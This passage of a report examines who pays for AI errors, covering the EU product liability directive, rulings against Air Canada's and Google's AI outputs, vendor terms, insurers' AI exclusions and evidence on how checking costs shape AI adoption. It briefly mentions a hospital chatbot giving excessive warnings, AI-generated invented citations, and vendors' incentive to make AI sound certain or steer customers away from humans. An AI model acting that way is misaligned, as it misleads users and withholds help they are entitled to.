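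The seller's ability to pay matters most for large jobs. In one of Bauer's cases, an English law firm with insurance cover of 5 million handles a matter worth 500,000. It could pay ten times the loss, so the courts' multiple of three sets the limit. If the insurer stops covering AI errors, Bauer assumes that the firm can pay only 750,000, or 1.5 times the loss. With a *θ*₀ of 0.80, the tolerable overlap then falls from 0.58 to 0.17.

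Bauer set these parameters using legal rules, industry benchmarks and assumptions rather than estimating them from market data. One important assumption is that a firm without insurance can pay 15% of what it could pay with insurance. At an overlap of 0.4, insured sellers can promise enough in twelve of the 24 combinations of job and country that Bauer studies. Without insurance, they can do so in only four, or in ten if the 15% is raised to 25%. Bauer runs a compliance firm, which could benefit from demand for stricter checks.

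The thresholds are sharp because they require full compensation. An American client with an 85% chance of proof would still recover 85% of the loss on average, and few clients would turn down that promise. The seller would also pay for most of its failures, so it would have a strong reason to avoid them.

Even much weaker liability can improve quality. In the two-firm market of Zhang and colleagues, liability makes unreliable AI more expensive to offer, so it helps even users who don't understand quality certificates. In the earlier example, a reliable product broke even, before fixed costs, if 30% of users understood its certificate. By the same equations, it would also break even if no users understood the certificate but firms had to pay for 30% of the extra harm from an unreliable product.

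### What the EU's new law covers

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI that runs in the cloud. The maker must pay for harm caused by a defect even if the maker was not careless, and no contract term can remove this duty. The directive also covers free products if a business supplies them. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

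The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured person only has to show that the product was probably defective or that the defect probably caused the harm. The company can still try to show otherwise.

Compensation is available for death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data, but not for a purely financial loss. Only individuals can claim, and property or data used for work has little protection. Applied to some typical AI errors, and assuming that the AI was defective, the rules give:

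| What happens | Does the directive cover the loss? |
|---|---|
| An AI misses a tumour on a scan and the patient gets worse | Yes |
| An AI agent deletes family photos that have no backup | Yes, if they had material value or were costly to restore |
| An AI agent deletes a company's customer records | No, because they are professional data |
| A chatbot drafts a lease that costs the tenant €1,000 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
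| A chatbot tells a sick person to wait and they get worse | Unclear |

The last case is unclear because the directive says that information is not a product. The EU's Court of Justice decided a similar case in 2021 under the old rules. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot that gave the same advice would be software, but its words would cause the harm, as the newspaper's did.

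The directive cannot help people who never learn that an AI harmed them. Individuals also cannot rely on it against a private company until it becomes national law. Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people bring fault-based claims, which in some countries can cover purely financial losses. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, the directive would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and, under certain conditions, presume that the provider's fault had caused the harm. The Commission proposed it in 2022 but saw little chance that governments would agree, and formally withdrew it in October 2025.

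*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want new liability rules, while centre-right members argue that the AI Act is enough. A Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes. The comparison makes a fair point about who should pay, but harm from AI can be much harder to notice than an exploding charger. A tenant, for example, may never notice a bad clause in a lease.

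### What courts have said about chatbots and AI search

Courts have also applied older rules to AI. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after his trip. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow this. Air Canada argued that it was not responsible for what the chatbot said. A Canadian tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It saw no reason why the customer should have known that one part of the website was right and another wrong.

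Moffatt met all the conditions for a successful claim. He noticed the error because the airline refused the refund, and he had a screenshot to prove it. He knew who ran the chatbot, and Air Canada could pay. If the chatbot had instead wrongly told him that no reduced fare existed, he would probably have paid full price and never found out.

A German appeals court reached a similar conclusion in May 2026. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a cosmetic surgery clinic's chatbot had said the clinic's two managing directors held specialist titles they did not have. The clinic argued that the chatbot was a third party, but the court rejected this defence, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). The clinic faces fines of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claims, although it can still appeal. A consumer association, not a patient, brought the case.

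Later that month, a Munich court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. The Overviews had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited pages made that connection, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). The court treated the Overviews as Google's own statements, whereas German courts had treated ordinary search results as other people's statements, for which a search engine was liable only in limited circumstances.

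Google argued that users could check the sources themselves. The court replied that users' ability to check does not normally free a company from liability for a false statement. Pew's data support the court's view, since hardly anyone clicks through to the sources and so checking does little to protect the people an answer harms. The court also found that Google could compare its answers with the pages they were based on, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*.

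The ruling is a temporary injunction, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. But Vetrugno (2026) points out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that other German courts have reasoned similarly under different laws.

The publishers had good reason to look for false statements about themselves. A voter who misses a deadline because of an AI answer has no comparable reason to investigate, and usually no financial loss to claim. So these rulings may make Google more careful about companies' reputations than about getting voting deadlines right.

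### American law

In the United States, product-liability law generally covers injuries and damaged property, and leaves purely financial losses to contract law. Courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. A federal appeals court rejected their product-liability claim against the publisher.

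A federal court in Florida drew a similar line in 2025, in a case over the death of a teenager who had used Character.AI's chatbots. It allowed product-liability claims about the app's design but not about the ideas the chatbots expressed, and the parties later settled. This distinction will be hard to apply to a wrong medical answer, which could be either a faulty idea or evidence of a faulty design.

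American courts may also give more weight to warnings than the Munich court did. In 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that a radio host had embezzled money. The court noted that ChatGPT warned users about possible errors and that the journalist had not believed the claim. But in July 2026 another judge refused to dismiss a defamation suit against Google over false AI statements about the activist Robby Starbuck, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). That decision does not settle whether Google is liable.

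### What vendors promise

Most AI vendors promise very little. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. It also limited its liability to the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user with a $20 monthly subscription could therefore recover at most $240, however much a wrong answer cost them. European consumers had separate terms.

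Companies that sell AI agents can also leave the risk with their customers. JPMorgan makes customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The new EU directive would not change this, because these losses are purely financial.

Vendors offer some guarantees. Since 2023, Microsoft has promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over what its AI produces, if they use the required safeguards. If the AI copies somebody's work, the copyright owner has a reason to notice and complain, so customers don't have to find the problem themselves. No outsider has a similar reason to look for weak reasoning in a company's internal reports.

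### Deloitte's partial refund

In Australia, an outsider did find mistakes in a consultant's report. In 2025 Deloitte delivered a review of a welfare compliance system to the federal government, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited works that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a GPT-4o model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

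The government could easily prove these mistakes because whether a book exists is a matter of fact. The government said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. If the references had been correct but the recommendations poor, it would have found it much harder to get any money back. Rudge had no duty to check the report and could do so only because the government had published it.

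### Paying only for results

Outcome-based pricing protects customers more simply, because they pay nothing until the AI achieves an agreed result. They don't have to sue or prove a loss, but both sides must be able to observe the result.

Customer service has become a common place to try charging for results. In 2023 Intercom began charging 99 cents for each conversation that its AI agent, Fin, resolved. It counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help.

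Suppose Fin resolves 600 of a shop's 1,000 conversations by this definition, but 60 of those customers leave with a wrong answer they believe. The shop pays $594, including about $59 for wrong answers. Moffatt's conversation with the airline chatbot might well have counted as resolved too, since he left with an answer he trusted.

This pricing removes the incentive to pad bills with unnecessary tokens, but it may encourage a vendor to make its AI sound certain or to discourage customers from asking for a person. A better test would be whether the customer contacts the company again within a month, or whether a promised refund arrives. Even then, the vendor has no reason to mention a cheaper option that the customer doesn't know about.

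Some lawyers work for a share of what their clients win. The client doesn't have to judge each hour of work, but still can't tell whether a better lawyer would have won more. The lawyer may also prefer a quick settlement to months of extra work that would mostly benefit the client. An AI vendor paid per result would have the same reason to stop early, though extra work by an AI costs much less than extra work by a lawyer.

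### Why insurers are cautious

Insurance can make a seller's promise credible even when the seller has little money. An insurer also sees claims from many customers, so it may notice a pattern that no single customer could. It can then charge careless firms more or require them to have their work checked.

But some insurers are excluding AI. Since January 2026, insurers have been able to add a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI to American general liability policies. Bauer reports that by spring 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers and other large insurers had filed to use this wording or their own. Insurers can still decide which policies to add it to. A law firm depends more on its professional liability cover, for which W.R. Berkley has written a separate, absolute AI exclusion. Bauer's calculations assume that every policy contains an exclusion, so they give an upper limit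 on the effect.

Errors shared across customers help explain insurers' caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 law firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of an AI error that costs $100,000. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, and will get more than 20 less than once every 500 years on average. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them all, the insurer instead faces a 1% chance each year of 1,000 claims at once. The average cost is $1 million a year in both cases, but in the second the insurer needs $100 million ready for a single bad year. Bauer notes that insurers do not give this reason in the exclusions.

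Other insurers, including Munich Re and insurers at Lloyd's of London, have started to sell cover specifically for AI. Bauer puts the available cover at roughly $10 million to $25 million per risk, which is enough for many small businesses but not for a large lawsuit.

Some policies insure an AI's measured performance. One, developed by the company Armilla and offered by Lloyd's insurers since 2025, covers losses if an AI performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. A drop in accuracy from 95% to 85%, for example, could lead to a payment. This helps when an update makes a product worse, but not when the AI keeps getting the expected 5% of answers wrong, and the client still doesn't know which answers those are.

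### Could liability do more harm than good?

A provider that has to pay for all the harm its AI causes may withdraw a useful service, because it receives only a small part of the benefit. Suppose a free chatbot's health answer is worth €1 to the average user, and the provider earns 2 cents from it. One answer in 10,000 causes €1,000 of harm, or 10 cents per answer on average. The service makes people better off by 90 cents per answer, but a provider that had to pay for the harm would lose money. It could charge for answers, but many people who can't afford a doctor might then go without advice.

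Without any liability, the provider has too little reason to make the service safer. Suppose an extra safeguard costs 1 cent per answer and halves the harm. Users would gain 5 cents per answer, but the provider would lose money by adding it. If the provider were liable only when it failed to take reasonable precautions, it would add the safeguard, still make a profit of 1 cent per answer and continue the service. But a court would have to decide which precautions were reasonable, and the provider would often know far more than anyone else about what was possible.

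Lawsuits around 1990 made suppliers of medical implant materials fear liability, and some stopped selling to implant makers. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that innovation in implants then fell sharply compared with other medical devices. AI companies that build on someone else's model could face the same problem if the model's developer restricted medical or legal uses. But the study does not show how many of the lost inventions would have been safe, and there is no comparable evidence yet for AI.

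A provider may become too cautious instead of withdrawing. The Chinese hospital chatbot described earlier, which gave many warnings about drugs and few about tests, may be an example. If a chatbot sends everyone with a headache to a doctor, the patients who didn't need to go will rarely sue over a lost afternoon and a fee. Liability that covers only missed illness can therefore replace undertreatment with overtreatment, which is harder to notice.

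The companies behind AI eye screening and Utah's prescription renewals have accepted legal liability for their AI, but only for a narrow task whose error rate they can measure. A general chatbot answers questions about everything from rashes to tax returns, and its provider can't test them all. Lawmakers could apply strict liability to specialised medical products and a standard of reasonable care to general chatbots. But a company could then avoid the stricter rule by offering the same medical advice through a general chatbot.

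## Does the cost of checking explain where AI has been adopted?

Liability changes who pays for an error, but buyers still have to decide whether to check an AI's work, trust it or do without it. If the decision rule describes that choice well, it should hold across the economy, not just in software, search, law and medicine. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by scoring tasks on the cost of checking alone and comparing the scores with how people use AI, and the closest studies measure something broader.

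### Scores for whole occupations

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) uses an AI model to score 17,951 tasks in 894 American occupations. The scores estimate how easily a developer could train an AI on each task by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives a reward for good results. Tasks that need a human body score zero. Scores for the rest depend on eight traits, including how easily someone can check the result, whether software can simulate the task and how soon feedback arrives. Data entry keyers, proofreaders and payroll clerks score highest.

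In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) compared an earlier version of these scores with the work people hand over to AI agents. They collected about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for their agents and shared on GitHub, a website for storing code. They measured how closely the files' descriptions resembled the tasks of 748 occupations. In the table, 1 would mean that two measures rank occupations identically, and 0 would mean that the rankings are unrelated.

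| Measure of the occupation | Rank correlation with delegation to agents |
|---|---|
| How easily AI could learn the work | 0.56 |
| Whether a language model with suitable software could halve the time it takes | 0.47 |
| How much people already use Claude for it | 0.26 |

The first figure may support the theory less than it appears to, because 44% of all tasks score zero for being physical. Much of the correlation may reflect only that few people write agent instructions for physical work such as roofing. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink found the same problem when they compared their scores with an older measure of exposure to AI. The correlation was 0.91 for all tasks but only 0.38 for those a computer could do. The instruction files also come from people who publish code, and a file that resembles an accountant's task doesn't prove that any accountant uses it.

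Better data on delegation would not isolate the effect of the cost of checking either, because the eight traits tend to rise and fall together. A single factor accounts for 69% of their variation.

*Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) separates producing a first version from judging whether it is right, and scores 19,265 tasks on that basis. If AI takes over production and people keep the judging, white-collar jobs that consist mostly of production should lose ground. These jobs have grown more slowly than others, but they have done so in every period since 2012, and the trend did not change after 2022. The link between production-heavy work and slower growth is about four fifths weaker within families of related occupations. Comparing the same occupation across industries that use more or less AI gives only weak evidence that AI has had an effect. Something older than generative AI probably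 explains most of the trend.

### What people delegate and what they supervise

Some of the most direct evidence comes from people explaining their own choices. In 2025, engineers at Anthropic said they tended to delegate work to AI when it was easy to check, unimportant or boring. Most thought they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of their work. They kept tasks that required "taste", although which tasks they kept was changing as models improved.

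They now delegate much more. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives their estimates of how long one person would need to read a week's output from their own agents:

| Department | Hours of reading per week |
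|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
| Engineering and research | 424 |

An engineer who spent 40 hours reading would get through 9% of their agents' text. Much of that text is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read. Still, the engineers' agents produce about 16 times as much per person as the legal and policy staff's agents, and engineers can run tests to check the output.

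Gan's model shows why tests matter so much here. The share of work that gets a check is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *c*,

where *m* is the share that machines can check and *c* is the share of the rest that people have time for. If machines can check 20% and people have time for half of the rest, 60% gets a check. If AI then doubles the amount of work, *c* falls to a quarter and the total to 40%. Where machines can check everything, the total stays at 100% however much the AI produces.

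Evidence from other users is less clear. In its June 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) rates how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation. Users leave the most to Claude when it makes apps, games or presentations, and the least when it does calculations or translations. Anyone can open an app and see whether it works, which fits the theory. But a translation gets a low rating because the original text leaves little to decide, and a user may accept it without checking a word. The ratings therefore reflect how much Claude is free to decide more than how closely users supervise it.

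Blog posts are harder for the theory to explain. In the median chat that produces one, the user and AI go back and forth 13 times, while the median user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes a single prompt. A blog post is equally easy to check in both, and how much people delegate also varies among conversations that use the same model. The product and the kind of person who chooses it must matter too, though someone who writes one prompt may still edit the post afterwards.

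Coding looks less dominant in OpenAI's data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that only about 4% of messages concerned programming, although many programmers use other tools. Writing made up about 40% of work-related messages. About two thirds of all writing requests were to edit, translate or otherwise change text the user supplied. People who wrote the original can usually judge the result quickly, at least in a language they can read.

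Usage data are also weak evidence of whether the AI did the job properly. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) rates occupations by how people use Microsoft's Copilot, partly by whether it completes the task. The paper cites a test in which people judging the same chats agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

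Official surveys record whether a business uses AI, but not how closely anyone supervises it. In Eurostat's 2024 survey of EU businesses with at least ten employees, 13.5% used AI. The share was 49% in information and communication, which includes software, and 31% in professional, scientific and technical services, which include law, accounting and consulting. Firms in these three fields sell many credence goods, but their staff can often judge work that their clients may be unable to judge.

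### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on real freelance projects, such as animations, product designs and data visualisations. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test and reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, according to Anthropic's announcement of the model, Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3%, about twice the rate of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

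Clients can see many of the faults in this kind of work, so the main obstacle in 2025 was probably that the AI wasn't good enough, not that its work was hard to check. Suppose a freelancer charges $600, the AI costs almost nothing, and the client hires the freelancer only if the AI's version is unacceptable. Trying the AI first then saves $15 on average at the 2025 success rate and $248 at the new one. If instructing the AI and inspecting its work takes an hour worth $50, trying it first wasn't worthwhile in 2025 but clearly is now.

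The judges could compare the AI's version with a professional's, which a client normally can't do. That makes little difference for an animation, but a technical drawing can look right and still have the wrong dimensions.

### Call centres

Customer service is another early use of AI. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. But the Philippine industry association says its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

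Both figures can be right, because the Philippine one covers more than call centres and companies may be moving the remaining calls to cheaper countries. The association also has an interest in showing that its industry is healthy.

Customers bear much of the loss when they believe wrong answers, so the theory predicts rapid adoption with hidden failures. Employment figures can't test this prediction because they don't measure how many answers are wrong. Cheaper service may also lead customers to ask more questions, which would protect jobs even if AI answered most of them.

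### How long do people spend checking?

Companies with something to sell ran the best-known surveys. The software company Workday commissioned a survey of 3,200 employees and managers, published in January 2026. It concluded that for every ten hours AI saves, people lose nearly four to correcting and redoing its work. BetterUp, a coaching company, surveyed 1,150 American office workers with Stanford researchers in 2025. Forty percent had received AI-made work in the previous month that looked finished but wasn't much use. The sender saved time, but each case took the recipient nearly two hours to deal with.

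These are people's own estimates, which may be wrong. The developers in METR's first trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down. Hours of checking are also hard to interpret. People may spend few hours checking because checks are easy or because they skip them, and they may spend many because the AI is poor or the work is important.

Karen Feigh, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, concludes in the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026) that existing studies do not establish a universal checking "tax". She adds that checking has no obvious end point because someone looking for errors doesn't know whether there are any.

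### Rival explanations

The theory's decision rule already includes price and the cost of an error, so neither is really a rival explanation. Capability, regulation and the way developers train models could each explain adoption without the theory.

Capability is necessary for adoption, as the freelance projects show, but it is not enough. Lee and colleagues' scores for several hundred occupations indicate that, on average, a language model with suitable software could at least halve the time needed for about half of an occupation's tasks. Use of Claude averages only 8% on a scale that Anthropic designed for comparison with such estimates, and it is close to zero in at least half of the occupations. The scale counts supervised use at half weight and leaves out other companies' products, so the true gap is smaller.

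Highly educated professionals are a better test. Among occupations that require a bachelor's degree, higher-paid ones have tasks that more closely match the shared agent instructions. Among those that require a master's degree or more, the match weakens as wages rise, even after controlling for what AI tools can do. Capability doesn't explain this, and neither does price, since replacing an hour of expensive work saves more. The cost of checking might, because checking the work takes an expensive person. But Lee and colleagues suggest that the work may be hard to specify in advance, or that professionals can choose how quickly to turn it into written procedures. Licensing rules could have a similar effect.

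Experienced workers are also more sceptical about how much of their work AI could do. In Anthropic's June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, people with at least 15 years of experience estimated a share about ten percentage points lower than beginners did. They may have harder jobs, or they may notice more of the AI's mistakes. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, says in Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that the value of an AI's research overview depends on the user's expertise in evaluating it.

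Regulation explains less about AI adoption in medicine than one might expect. AI eye screening spread slowly even with a regulator's approval, while asking ChatGPT health questions became common without it. Patients can't easily check the answers from either, so the difficulty of checking doesn't explain the difference in adoption, and price and convenience are better explanations.

Regulation may affect adoption more than ease of training does in air traffic control and nuclear power. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink rate both kinds of work as easy to train AI for, since results are easy to check and software can simulate the task. AI should therefore take over these control rooms early if ease of training determines adoption, but late if regulation or the harm an error could cause matters more. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink have not yet compared their scores with actual adoption.

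Staff resistance sometimes prevents adoption. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on the interviews, describes some companies that built automation tools and then shelved them, and a law firm that returned to its old process after employees objected.

### Checks for training and checks for users

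Training is the hardest explanation to separate from the cost of checking, because the kind of test that lets programmers check an AI's code also helped make the AI good at coding.

But an output that is easy for the developer to check may be hard for the user to check, and vice versa. A developer can score a translation against one by a professional, while the customer may not be able to read it. Someone who asks for edits to a report can see at once whether they got what they wanted, but the developer can't easily score the edits by computer.

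| | User can check easily | User can't check easily |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer can score automatically** | Code that has to run | Translation into a language the user can't read |
| **Developer can't** | Edits to the user's own report | Advice on whether to settle a lawsuit |

People would mainly use AI for the work in the top row if only training mattered, and for the work on the left if only the user's check mattered.

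Editing supports the view that adoption depends on whether users can check the output. It is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT at work, even though Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink consider the desk work of writers and editors hard to train on relative to its exposure to AI. The available data could also explain this, since models learned to write from huge amounts of existing text before anyone scored their answers. Translation fits an explanation based on training and data better, because people relied on machine translation into languages they couldn't read long before chatbots. Legal advice supports neither explanation, and people who ask a chatbot for it often can't afford a lawyer.

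An employer could separate the two explanations by giving a randomly chosen half of its staff a tool that makes an AI's reports easier to check, by linking each claim to the passage that supports it. If those staff delegated more reports than their colleagues did, the AI's training could not be the reason, because both groups would be using the same AI.
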